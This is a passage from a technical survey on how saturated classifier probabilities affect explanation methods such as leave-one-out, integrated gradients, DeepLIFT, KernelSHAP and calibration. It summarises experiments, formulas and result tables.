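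On artificial images of a square against a background, this method changed every decision, while three earlier methods changed between 3% and 32%. Without smoothing, it changed only 2%. The smoothing combines several techniques, including one that trains the network to give less extreme probabilities, so the experiment does not show how much of the problem was due to saturation. Smoothing did not always give the method an advantage. On photographs of smiling faces, it changed 81% of decisions, while the earlier methods changed at least 99%.

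### Changed decisions on unrealistic inputs

A search that changes the decision may still explain little. Goldwasser and Hooker note that adjusting pixels by gradient descent tends to produce adversarial examples, in which the class changes but a person can hardly see a difference. They instead adjust the image's compact representation inside a generative model, so each step should produce another realistic image. In one example, a handwritten 6 that a network had read as a 0 grows a longer stroke at the top left, and the probability of "6" rises from 0.15 to 0.70. Part of that rise comes from the generative model itself, since encoding and redrawing the digit without any adjustment brought the probability to 0.27.

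Even a realistic counterfactual can work only because the classifier reacts to quirks that have little to do with its general behaviour. Bender and colleagues check for this by testing each counterfactual on another imitation of the classifier, trained from a different random start. On face photographs with an artificial copyright tag, one earlier method changed 88.5% of the original classifier's decisions, but only 12.4% of those counterfactuals also worked on the imitation. For their own method, the figures were 94% and 100%. A method's success rate can therefore be high even when most of its counterfactuals depend on details of one network.

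Deleting words can also produce unrealistic inputs, which risks missingness bias. In Example A, deleting the only counterfactual set leaves just the word "long" in the review.

### Counterfactuals that fail after retraining

Most searches stop as soon as the class changes, which leaves the altered input just across the decision boundary. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) tested whether such counterfactuals still work after the network is retrained. For six datasets of medical and financial records, they trained 100 further networks that differed only in their random starting values, and another 100 with one training example left out each time.

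Many counterfactuals failed on the new networks, including up to 94% of those from one method on data about epileptic seizures. Black and colleagues then proposed Stable Neighbor Search, which starts from an existing counterfactual and looks nearby for a point where the network is confident in the new class and its output changes slowly. The table compares counterfactuals chosen for the smallest distance with the improved versions, on networks with new starting values:

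| Data | Failures, smallest distance | Failures, improved | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 56% | 6% | 4.49 | 6.23 |
| Taiwanese credit | 72% | 4% | 2.65 | 4.68 |
| Home-equity loans | 61% | 0% | 0.11 | 1.71 |
| Seizures | 77% | 13% | 8.23 | 9.60 |
| Heart monitoring of unborn babies | 49% | 0% | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Warfarin doses | 30% | 0% | 0.54 | 0.90 |

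The stable counterfactuals are farther from the original input, but distance alone does not make a counterfactual stable. In a deep network, moving an input away from one part of the decision boundary can bring it closer to another. Distance explained at most 6% of the variation in failure rates on five of the six datasets, and at most 17% on the sixth.

This remedy is more limited for explanations by deletion, because deleting words can remove evidence for the original class but cannot add evidence for another. In Example A, no deletion takes the log-odds below −0.5. If retraining raised the classifier's starting value from 0 to 0.6, the review would stay positive whichever words an explainer deleted.

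Replacing words can lower the log-odds more than deleting them. Suppose "dreadful" lowers the log-odds by 6. Replacing "superb" with "dreadful" would then take them from 9 to −1, so one substitution would change the prediction, which otherwise takes three deletions. Deleting "funny" as well would bring the log-odds to −3.5 and give "negative" a probability of 0.97. But the substitution works mainly because "dreadful" is strong evidence against the film. It doesn't show that the original decision depended on "superb", since the classifier would still have called the review positive without that word.

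## Do gradient-based explanations fail for the same reason?

An explainer with access to a model's internals can use the gradient instead of removing parts of the input. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each input value changes, and one backward pass through the network calculates it for all the input values. Many explainers rank pixels or words by the gradient, or by the gradient times the input value. That product estimates the effect of setting the value to zero, but it assumes that the output changes at a constant rate as the value moves to zero.

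Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, give a small example in which this assumption fails. A network with one input computes

$$y = 2x, \qquad z = \min(y, 1)$$

(The paper prints "max", but only the minimum levels off at 1 as the text describes.) If $x$ is 1, then $y$ is 2 and $z$ is 1. A slight change in $x$ leaves $z$ at 1, so the gradient is zero. Setting $x$ to 0 lowers $z$ to 0, so the leave-one-out score is 1, which captures the effect that the gradient misses.

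With a second input, gradients and input removal can both fail. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network whose output is in effect $\min(i_1 + i_2, 1)$. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero for each, and removing either one leaves the output at 1. The two inputs are redundant evidence, as in Example R.

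### Flat at the softmax or flat inside the network

The softmax can also make a gradient small. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability is

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla \ell$$

where $\ell$ again stands for the log-odds and $p(1-p)$ is the slope of the probability curve. Suppose the presence of each word in Example A is a number that can vary between 0 and 1. The gradients of the log-odds are then 4, 3, 2.5 and −0.5, and those of the probability are 0.00049, 0.00037, 0.00031 and −0.00006. The second set is tiny but, unlike the leave-one-out scores, has the same proportions as the first.

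In exact arithmetic, the softmax can make a gradient map fainter without changing its ranking of the inputs. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* found quite different rankings for the probability and the log-probability of the same token. The softmax cannot explain that difference, because the two gradients differ only by a constant factor at any one input. Rounding or later processing of the gradients might explain it.

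A flat region inside the network is more damaging because it can remove one feature's gradient while leaving another's intact, and switching to log-odds doesn't restore the lost gradient. Yu and colleagues encounter this limit with training documents. Log-odds keep the gradient at the logits away from zero, but guaranteeing the same for the model's parameters would require a further assumption about the network.

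### Photographs from black to full brightness

In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) found that the flat regions were common in GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time. The network labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When they blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the pixels there weren't needed for the decision.

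They then took 30 random photographs and raised the brightness of each from black to its full value. For most, the probability of the top class had levelled off by about a fifth of full brightness. The logit of the top class levelled off too, as did the activations in the network's intermediate layers, so the softmax was not the only cause. Some photographs whose final probability was well below one showed the same pattern. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the gradients of important features flatten only once the network has learned those features well.

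A flat brightness curve does not mean that every pixel has a gradient of zero. If $\alpha$ is the brightness, the slope of the curve is

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

where $F$ is the output and $x_i$ the full value of pixel $i$. The sum can be zero because all its terms are small, or because large positive and negative terms cancel. The curve also describes only one kind of change. A network that has learned to recognise objects in dim light may respond little to brightness and still depend on the object being there.

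### Averaging the gradient along a path

The remedy they proposed, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over the whole way from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it for a straight path as

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For an image, the baseline can be a black picture; for a text, it can be a set of word vectors that are all zero. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. The scores have a property called completeness, which means that they add up to the total change in the output:

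$$\sum_i IG_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

In the network with $z = \min(2x, 1)$, the gradient is 2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5 and 0 from 0.5 to 1. Its average is 1, and multiplying it by the change in $x$, which is also 1, gives a score of 1, which equals the change in $z$.

The method also works with the softmax in Example A. If all four words fade in together, the log-odds rise from 0 to 9 and the probability from 0.5 to 0.99988. Integrated gradients of the probability are 0.222 for "superb", 0.167 for "moving", 0.139 for "funny" and −0.028 for "long", in the same proportions as the evidence. By comparison, the leave-one-out score of "superb" was 0.0066.

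Gradients can saturate even when the prediction is not confident, and integrated gradients can still correct for it. In the 2016 experiments, a language model gave the word "than" a probability of 0.53 after "the shareholders claimed more". No gradient was larger than 0.0054, and the one for "more" was slightly negative. Integrated gradients gave "more" a score of 0.66, and the scores for the four words added up to 0.532.

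Redundant evidence is harder, because the result depends on how the network combines it. For $\min(i_1 + i_2, 1)$ with both inputs at 1, integrated gradients give each input 0.5. For a maximum, as in Example R, they can give all the attribution to one input. *IG2* (2024) uses an example in which $x_2$ stays below $x_1$ along the whole straight path. The gradient of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with respect to $x_2$ is therefore always zero, and so is its average, so $x_2$ gets no attribution.

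### Noise from the flat stretch

The output may barely change along most of the path. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) tested whether the gradients from that part are harmless, using 2,500 images and three networks. They explained logits, so the softmax was not involved. They split each path at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its rise, which was on average between 28% and 49% of the way along, depending on the network.

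By completeness, the flat stretch after that point contributes exactly 10% of the sum of the pixel scores. But the Euclidean norm of its scores was 1.7 to 2.5 times that of the steep stretch, because positive and negative scores cancel in the sum but not in the norm. For example, two pixels with scores of 5 and −5 add nothing to the sum, but they can be the most prominent ones in the map.

Miglani and colleagues therefore kept only the part before the split, a variant called Left IG. To measure faithfulness, they removed pixels in order of score, once with the highest first and once with the lowest first, and took the area between the two output curves (larger is better). To measure sensitivity, they added slight noise to the image and recorded the largest relative change in the map (smaller is better).

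| Network | Size of flat-stretch scores relative to steep-stretch scores | Faithfulness, full path | Faithfulness, Left IG | Sensitivity, full path | Sensitivity, Left IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 2.48 | 0.249 | 0.284 | 0.571 | 0.534 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.77 | 0.146 | 0.171 | 0.807 | 0.771 |
| VGG-19 | 1.73 | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.712 | 0.597 |

Faithfulness improved by 11% to 17%, a modest gain given how much of the map came from the flat stretch. The scores from the flat stretch alone still reached 0.081 to 0.157, so they were somewhat useful despite the noise.

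Miglani and colleagues show that explaining probabilities instead of logits multiplies the gradient of the target class's logit by $p(1-p)$. The full formula, which Lerma and Lucas (2023) give in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, also includes the gradients of the rival logits. The factor $p(1-p)$ is almost zero when the probability levels off near one, so it suppresses the noisy gradients. If the probability levels off at 0.6, the noise remains because the factor is 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25.

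The factor that shrinks the plain gradient of a confident decision almost to zero can therefore help integrated gradients. By this reasoning, integrated-gradients maps of probabilities could even be cleaner for confident decisions than for uncertain ones, though Miglani and colleagues did not test that.

### DeepLIFT's reference input

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, avoids flat regions without following a path. It runs the network on the actual input and on a reference input, such as a black image, and records how much every unit's activation differs between the two. Where ordinary backpropagation would use the gradient of a unit, the method's Rescale rule uses a ratio of these differences:

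$$m = \frac{\Delta \text{output}}{\Delta \text{input}}$$

In the network with $z = \min(2x, 1)$ and a reference of $x = 0$, $y$ differs by 2 and $z$ by 1, so the ratio for the second step is ½, whereas the gradient was zero. Multiplying ½ by the first step's ratio of 2 and by the difference of 1 in $x$ gives a score of 1. For $\min(i_1 + i_2, 1)$, the same rule gives each input 0.5. The scores add up to the output's difference from the reference, and calculating them takes a single backward pass.

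Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can produce different scores for two networks that compute the same function, because its ratios depend on the intermediate steps. Integrated gradients avoid this problem because they depend only on the function.

Comparing the input with a reference does not remove the effect of the softmax either. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a classifier whose log-odds are $x_1 + x_2$, with both values zero in the reference. If $x_1$ is 50 and $x_2$ is 0, the probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and $x_1$ gets a score of 0.5. If both are 100, the probability rises by the same amount and each gets 0.25, although each contributes twice as much to the log-odds as $x_1$ did in the first case. They therefore explain the logits instead of the probabilities, and subtract the average contribution across all classes.

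An experiment on handwritten digits by Shrikumar and colleagues suggests that flat regions inside a network are not always a serious problem. They used each method's scores to choose which pixels to erase, up to a fifth of the image, to turn one digit into another, and measured the change in log-odds between the two digits. Integrated gradients did about as well as the gradient times the input, so they concluded that saturation was not common on those images. DeepLIFT did better than both when it handled positive and negative contributions separately.

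### Which part of the path should count?

Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, took the idea behind Left IG further. Instead of cutting the path at a threshold, they weight each gradient by how fast the output is rising at that point:

$$IDG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha$$

They also take more samples where the output rises steeply. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) does nearly the opposite. It averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from points along the path, and this is equivalent to a weight that never falls on the way to the input. The scores for $\min(2x, 1)$ at $x = 1$ show how much the weighting matters:

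| Method | Weight of the gradients | Score of $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | only the gradient at the input | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | equal along the path | 1 |
| Left IG | equal until 90% of the rise, then zero | 0.9 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | the slope of the output | 2 |
| Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients, uniform sampling | rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 0.25 |

The scores from Integrated Decision Gradients add up to the integral of the squared slope, not to the output change of 1. The method therefore does not satisfy completeness, although Walker and colleagues state that it does. This does not matter for ranking pixels, but the scores are no longer shares of the output.

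On 5,000 images, their method did best on all four tests for each of three networks. The deletion test removes the top-ranked pixels first and measures the area under the curve of the falling probability, so a lower score is better. On ResNet101, integrated gradients scored 0.181, Left IG 0.148 and the new method 0.108. In a separate comparison on the same network, the new sampling alone lowered the score of ordinary integrated gradients from 0.167 to 0.146, the new weights alone lowered it to 0.135, and both together lowered it to 0.110.

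A steep stretch near the start of the path may reflect the network's response to a nearly black picture more than its response to the photograph. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, show this risk with a function of two variables. They moved a small bump in the function around a circle, far from the point they were explaining. The integrated gradients at that point changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the path from the baseline. Giving steep stretches more weight would presumably make this effect stronger.

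Their own method, Reveal-IG, averages the output over many noisy copies of the image and gradually reduces the noise. On 1,000 photographs and two networks, it came first or second on every measure, against methods that included Integrated Decision Gradients. Its lead was largest on tests of whether positive scores mark evidence for the class and negative scores mark evidence against it, and smaller on tests that ignored the sign.

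### The baseline matters more than the route

Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, doubt that the shape of the path deserves so much attention. By completeness, changing the path between the same two endpoints cannot change the sum of the scores and can only move credit from some features to others. If each feature adds its own amount to the logit, as in Example A, every path gives identical scores. Changing the baseline does change the sum. With a black baseline and a straight path, black pixels always get a score of zero, even if they form the object.

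They tested curved paths that image generators produce to keep the intermediate pictures realistic, but straight lines between the same endpoints did as well or better. The best of the 15 methods they compared replaced the black baseline with random noise and averaged over several such baselines. It ranked first on seven of nine measures and second on the other two.

Stability and low noise do not guarantee that a map is faithful, either, as Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) warn in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. Their method keeps pixel weights nearly equal where the gradients are small and lets them differ more where the gradients are large. On six networks, small changes to the image altered their maps about 55 times less than those of the next-best method. In tests that removed or restored pixels in ranked order, however, their average lead was only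 0.44%.

The methods' rankings also vary between tests. Guided IG, which changes the pixels with small gradients first to avoid noisy regions, beat ordinary integrated gradients in the deletion test on all three of Walker and colleagues' networks. In Myana and colleagues' version of the test, it did worse than ordinary integrated gradients on all six networks, including ResNet101, which was in both studies.

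In language models, the benefit of integrating gradients along a path can depend on the task. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scores attention heads and other internal components by how much they contribute to an answer. On four arithmetic tasks, the gradient times the activation reached only 0.14 on a benchmark where integrated gradients reached 0.91 to 1.20. On four tests of subject-verb agreement, the two methods were almost equal. Saturation could explain the gap in arithmetic, but the comparison does not separate its effect from other possible causes.

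### Answers that follow a chain of thought

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, asked how to find the attention heads that such a model needs, so that a developer can remove the others to shrink it. The study covers two models with about 1.5 billion parameters and two with about 7 billion, on school mathematics problems.

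Mishra scored each head without gradients, by measuring how much the model's loss rises when the head's average output replaces its actual output. The loss is the negative log-probability of a chosen set of tokens. The measure is therefore a leave-one-out score for an internal component rather than part of the input.

The final answer normally repeats what the chain of thought already states, so its tokens are easy to predict, even though they are the obvious ones to choose. Their average loss was between 0.00009 and 0.0036, which corresponds to probabilities of about 0.9999 and 0.996. Removing the chain of thought from the context raised the loss by 1.24 to 1.65.

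Scores can be high even when the starting loss is low, because the loss can rise without limit. However, removing a moderate amount of evidence barely changes the loss when the probability is near one. In the two models that had learned from a larger model's reasoning, a single head accounted for at least 96% of the total importance, which left hardly any scores for ranking the other heads.

Mishra then removed the lowest-ranked heads, using either this ranking or one based on the loss over the reasoning tokens. With the same number of heads removed, the two smaller models were 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points less accurate under the answer-based ranking than under the reasoning-based one. Of the larger models, one was 20.5 points less accurate and the other 1.1 points more accurate, but with only three repetitions each, neither difference was clearly different from zero.

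A control in the same study suggests that saturation did not cause the poor ranking. Mishra also ranked the heads by the loss on the answer tokens without the chain of thought, where the loss was well above zero. Pruning by this ranking was just as harmful, at 27.6 and 35.9 points worse than pruning by the reasoning tokens. Both answer-based rankings measure which heads help the model produce an answer, but a model that solves problems step by step also needs the heads that help write the steps.

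## Does explaining log-odds instead of probabilities help?

An explainer can avoid the flat part of the probability curve by converting each probability to log-odds before comparing them. In Example A this recovers the classifier's sum exactly. Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values on the log-odds scale both equal the words' contributions, because each word adds the same amount whatever the order. On the probability scale, the two methods give different pictures:

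| Word | Leave-one-out, probability | Shapley value, probability | Either method, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.0066 | 0.198 | 4 |
| moving | 0.0023 | 0.178 | 3 |
| funny | 0.0014 | 0.161 | 2.5 |
| long | −0.00005 | −0.038 | −0.5 |

Leave-one-out scores on probabilities exaggerate how much more "superb" contributes than "funny", while Shapley values on probabilities understate it, reducing the ratio from 1.6 to 1.2.

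*From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) proves a similar result for weighted naive Bayes, a classifier whose log-odds are a sum of one contribution per feature. With two classes and a suitable reference distribution, the Shapley values differ from these contributions only by a shift that is the same for every input.

Converting to log-odds does not help leave-one-out scores in Example R, because the log-odds stay at 5 when either phrase is deleted. Shapley values credit both phrases on either scale, with 4 units each in log-odds or 0.47 each in probability, because they average over partial inputs.

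### No consistent gain on ordinary text

Delaunay tested the remedy in November 2026 on typed decision models. The audit covers seven open models with 0.4 to 27 billion parameters and five benchmarks of 300 cases each. In two benchmarks, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The other three contain, respectively, emergency triage notes, attempts to hijack a model's instructions, and notes with planted rules.

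Delaunay used KernelSHAP, which deletes random groups of words and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. Delaunay ran it once on the probability of the predicted class and once on its log-odds, a standard setting in the SHAP library. Both versions use the same 512 altered copies of an input, so the second needs no extra queries. Delaunay clipped all probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999 to keep the logarithm finite.

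A full test takes more than 1,000 queries per input, so the comparison on ordinary text used 60 sentence pairs, 40 triage notes and six of the seven models. Delaunay removed the top-ranked 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averaged the resulting drops in the output. A larger drop means a more faithful ranking.

Each ranking did slightly better on its own scale. For all six models, the ranking from probabilities produced the larger drop in probability, by 0.001 to 0.014, and the ranking from log-odds produced the larger drop in log-odds, by about 1%. None of these differences was statistically significant. On an ordinary language model queried for a single token, the ranking from probabilities produced the larger drop on both scales.

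The choice of scale for a removal test matters because a large drop in log-odds can be a tiny drop in probability. A removal that lowers the probability from 0.9999 to 0.99 counts as 0.01 in probability but 4.6 in log-odds. A removal that lowers it from 0.7 to 0.3 counts as 0.4 in probability and 1.7 in log-odds, and only this one changes a two-class decision. Averaging the drop in log-odds therefore counts evidence that barely moves a saturated probability, but it can also give high scores to rankings that never bring the decision close to changing.

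The averages conceal larger differences between tasks. These are the results for Tev1-0.8B, one of the smaller models:

| Task | Drop in probability, ranked by probability | Drop in probability, ranked by log-odds | Drop in log-odds, ranked by probability | Drop in log-odds, ranked by log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, three options | 0.658 | 0.664 | 4.71 | 4.93 |
| Sentence pairs, yes or no | 0.563 | 0.497 | 4.99 | 4.81 |
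| Triage, three options | 0.453 | 0.446 | 2.87 | 2.81 |
| Triage, yes or no | 0.422 | 0.445 | 2.46 | 2.68 |

The log-odds version did better than the probability version on the yes-or-no triage questions, where the probabilities were saturated. It did clearly worse on the yes-or-no sentence pairs, where the probabilities were not saturated, even when the test measured log-odds.

Across all the triage notes that Tev1-0.8B classified correctly, about 48% of the top-ranked words came from sentences with real clinical signs, whether KernelSHAP used log-odds or probabilities. Log-odds can look better in individual cases. For the stroke patient with a probability of 0.987, KernelSHAP on log-odds ranked "droop", "slurred" and "sudden" first, while KernelSHAP on probabilities put "ambulance" second and "droop" fifth. But LIME also put the three stroke symptoms first using probabilities.

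### Leverage near zero and the effect of clipping

The log-odds scale stretches the bottom of the probability range as much as the top. Going from 0.0001 to 0.01 is a change of 4.6 units, the same as going from 0.5 to 0.99. Deleting many words often brings the probability of the original class close to zero, and the classifier no longer predicts that class at either 0.0001 or 0.01. A linear model fitted to log-odds must still fit the difference, which may distort the scores. Delaunay attributes the loss on the unsaturated sentence pairs to the leverage of these near-zero probabilities.

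The total is affected too, because Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output on the full input and on the empty one. If the probability is 0.9 for the full text and 0.0001 for the empty text, the scores sum to 11.4 units of log-odds, of which 9.2 come from the rise from 0.0001 to 0.5.

Clipping limits the leverage but brings back a ceiling. Delaunay's limits keep the log-odds between −9.21 and 9.21. At a temperature of 0.5, the review in Example A has log-odds of 18, and at least 10 after any single deletion. Clipping would set all these values to 9.21, so all four leave-one-out scores would be zero. An interface that rounds probabilities to two decimals imposes an even lower ceiling.

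Delaunay found that the choice of limit hardly mattered for KernelSHAP. The word rankings were identical for limits between 0.00001 and 0.001, and at 0.01 their correlation with the default ranking was still 0.995. The rankings are probably this stable because KernelSHAP averages over many altered inputs. For leave-one-out scores in Example A, a limit of 0.01 would again make every score zero, even at the normal temperature.

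Some explainers replace a removed element with many substitutes and average the outputs. Their results depend on whether they average before or after converting to log-odds. Suppose one substitute gives log-odds of 0 and another gives 4. The average log-odds are 2, but the average probability is 0.74, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives conditions under which the Shapley values match the statistical evidence in each feature. The model's probabilities must be correct, the substitutes must be realistic given the remaining features, and the explainer must average the probabilities before converting to log-odds.

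Neither version of KernelSHAP described the models well. On the yes-or-no sentence pairs, the linear fit explained a median of 3% of the variation in probability and 33% of the variation in log-odds. Delaunay warns against comparing the two figures because they measure fit to different quantities. Both are low enough to suggest that the words interact strongly.

### Planted rules with one or several code words

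To study interactions with a known answer, Delaunay wrote routine medical notes and inserted meaningless code words. In one note, a patient asks about a minor sunburn and the word "saffron" appears. The question given to the model includes a rule, for example that any note with "saffron" counts as an emergency. Other rules apply if a note contains either of two words, any of three words, or only if two words occur together.

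Delaunay explained only decisions in which the model had obeyed the rule, using the first six such cases for each model and type of rule. Laya almost never obeyed the rules, but every model with at least three billion parameters did so in 85% to 96% of cases.

With an either-or rule, the code words are redundant evidence and the outputs are usually saturated. For one model, 94% of these outputs had a probability above 0.95. The share of top-ranked words that were really code words was:

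| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP, probability | KernelSHAP, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Either of two words | 64% | 74% | 98% | 99% |
| Any of three words | 66% | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Both of two words | 97% | 96% | 97% | 96% |

As in Example R, averaging over partial inputs found the redundant words and the scale made no real difference.

A ranking does not reveal whether two words are interchangeable or only work together, since both get equal credit either way. An interaction index can. For two words $a$ and $b$ with nothing else present, it is

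$$I_{ab} = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\varnothing)$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty text. A negative value means that the words together do less than the sum of their separate effects, as redundant words do, and a positive value means that they do more. The Shapley version averages this quantity over different selections of the other words. Delaunay computed it for all pairs among the five top-ranked words, which takes 32 queries, and gave both scales the same five words. A rule counted as recovered if the index picked out the right words and had the right sign.

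| Rule | Outputs explained | Recovered from probabilities | Recovered from log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two words | 81 | 87.7% | 97.5% |
| Any of three words | 80 | 82.5% | 96.3% |
| Both of two words | 79 | 100% | 91.1% |

All three differences were statistically significant, although the 240 outputs come from only 47 different notes.

Example A suggests why log-odds help with redundant words. The effects of "superb" and "moving" add up in log-odds, so their interaction is 0 on that scale, but it is −0.44 in probability because the probability curve flattens near one. If many ordinary pairs look redundant in this way, the pair that really is redundant hardly stands out. Log-odds have the opposite problem with rules that need both words, because a note with only one of them has a probability near zero, where changes that don't matter to the decision become large in log-odds.

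Saturation cannot fully explain why log-odds help. The ordinary language model Qwen3.5-4B was just as saturated on the either-or rules, but using log-odds brought no improvement there. Delaunay infers that the benefit depends partly on how typed decision models produce their answers.

Choosing the better scale seems to require knowing the rule in advance. Delaunay therefore proposes evaluating the formula for $I_{ab}$ directly, which takes four queries. This gave the right sign in 98% to 100% of cases on both scales. An explainer would then use log-odds for redundant pairs and probabilities for pairs that only work together. But Delaunay tested this on the true code words, so the result doesn't show how well the method works when the initial ranking picks the wrong pair.

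### Can another model use the explanation?

An explanation of a classifier's decision should help someone predict its decisions on other inputs. Delaunay asked four language models to predict Tev1-0.8B's decisions on 55 notes with planted rules, 30 of which contained only some of the code words. The four models received each note and a summary of an explanation, but not the rule.

| Predicting model | No explanation | Shapley values, log-odds | With interactions, probability | With interactions, log-odds |
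|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 80.0% | 80.0% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Nimble-9B | 74.5% | 80.0% | 90.9% | 96.4% |
| Gemma4-8B | 81.8% | 81.8% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| Tev1-4B | 80.0% | 81.8% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding the signs of the interactions. This took Gemma4-31B from zero to ten correct answers on the ten notes that contained just one of two required words. The scale made a difference only for Nimble-9B, which gave three more correct answers out of 55. Two of the four models hardly benefited from any explanation.

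### Raw logits, log-odds and the runner-up

An explainer with access to a model's internals can also use the raw logit of the predicted class, which does not saturate at the softmax. But Lerma and Lucas point out that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change each logit's gradient by any amount while leaving all the probabilities unchanged. Two networks that return identical probabilities for every image could therefore have completely different explanations. Log-odds and margins avoid this problem because the shared function cancels out.

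*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives a related result for Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to combine a network's internal feature maps into one heatmap. If $E_k$ is the heatmap for the logit of class $k$, the heatmap for the probability of class $c$ is

$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(E_c - E_k)$$

Regions that support the predicted class and its rivals equally cancel out of the probability heatmap but remain in the raw-logit heatmap. However, when $p_c$ is near one, every $p_k$ in the sum is tiny, so the probability heatmap is weak. Dividing it by $p_c(1-p_c)$ gives the log-odds heatmap, which keeps the comparison with the rivals and restores the strength without changing the ranking of the regions.

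Researchers still disagree about which output is best for gradient methods. Lerma and Lucas recommend logits for methods whose gradients can vanish, such as Grad-CAM, and probabilities for methods that integrate gradients along a path. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of output as a confounding factor when comparing explanation methods, because different outputs lead to different attributions. Yang and colleagues therefore look for one consistent setup before comparing methods on networks trained to respond to a planted pattern. The flattening that Miglani and colleagues measured inside a network affects all of these outputs.

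With more than two classes, one must also choose whether to compare the predicted class with all its rivals, using the log-odds, or only with the runner-up, using the margin. For small changes, the change in the log-odds is approximately the average change in the predicted class's lead over each rival, weighted by that rival's share of the remaining probability. If the runner-up has almost all of the remaining probability, the log-odds and the margin give nearly the same scores.

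The log-odds against all rivals and the lead over the runner-up can change by very different amounts when removing a word raises the score of a different rival. In the earlier example of a customer's message, deleting "invoice" changes the decision from "billing" to "refund". The lead of "billing" over "technical", the original runner-up, falls by only 1.5, but its log-odds against all rivals fall by 3.95, from 2.87 to −1.08. Delaunay prefers log-odds against all rivals because they need no arbitrary reference class. A comparison with the runner-up is more useful to someone who wants to know why the message went to "billing" and not to "technical".

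In a typed decision model, the caller supplies the competing options. If a model scored each option separately, the log-ratio between two options would not depend on the others. But these models can consider the whole list when scoring an option, so Brom and Weigang tested what happens when the list changes. For 200 requests per language, they kept the chosen option and its runner-up and replaced the other three options twice.

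In 68% to 79% of the requests, the decision or the runner-up changed, so the original comparison no longer applied. Where both stayed the same, the most influential part of the request was usually stable too, compared with a control that only reordered the options. For Laya, each of these comparisons used only 42 to 52 requests. Brom and Weigang conclude that a caller who changes the options has to recompute the explanation. Explanations of log-odds against all rivals also have to be recomputed, because new rivals change the log-odds.

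### Calibration as a remedy

Recalibrating an overconfident classifier with a higher temperature moves its probabilities away from one without changing its decisions or their counterfactual sets. At a temperature of 3, deleting "superb" in Example A lowers the probability by 0.11 instead of 0.0066, and deleting "funny" lowers it by 0.055. The scores become large enough to notice, but with two classes, changing the temperature doesn't change their order.

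Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, tried raising the temperature of text classifiers and found that the explanations did not improve. They explain that a higher temperature lowers confidence for both the full and shortened texts, so picking out the influential words remains just as difficult.

One proposal replaces the probability with the share of the most similar training examples that belong to the predicted class. On film reviews averaging 20 words, leave-one-out scores based on this share highlighted 3.7 words per review, compared with 5.8 for scores based on probability. But redundant evidence was still a problem. When a review expressed the same opinion in four different ways, removing one of them hardly changed the share, and sometimes no word received a notable score.

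For images, Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) report better results in *Calibrate to Interpret*. They compared explanations of several networks, on three datasets, before and after calibration. They measured faithfulness by blurring the top-ranked pixels first and recording how fast the probability fell. Calibration helped two methods that alter the image, RISE and Meaningful Perturbation, and had little effect on gradient methods. When they varied the temperature for Meaningful Perturbation, the probability fell fastest at the temperature that calibrated the network best.

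A temperature can change the results of RISE and Meaningful Perturbation because neither method simply ranks single removals. RISE averages probabilities over many randomly masked images, which mixes values from the flat and steep parts of the curve. Meaningful Perturbation searches for a small mask that makes the probability fall, and rescaling the probability changes how much the fall counts relative to the size of the mask.

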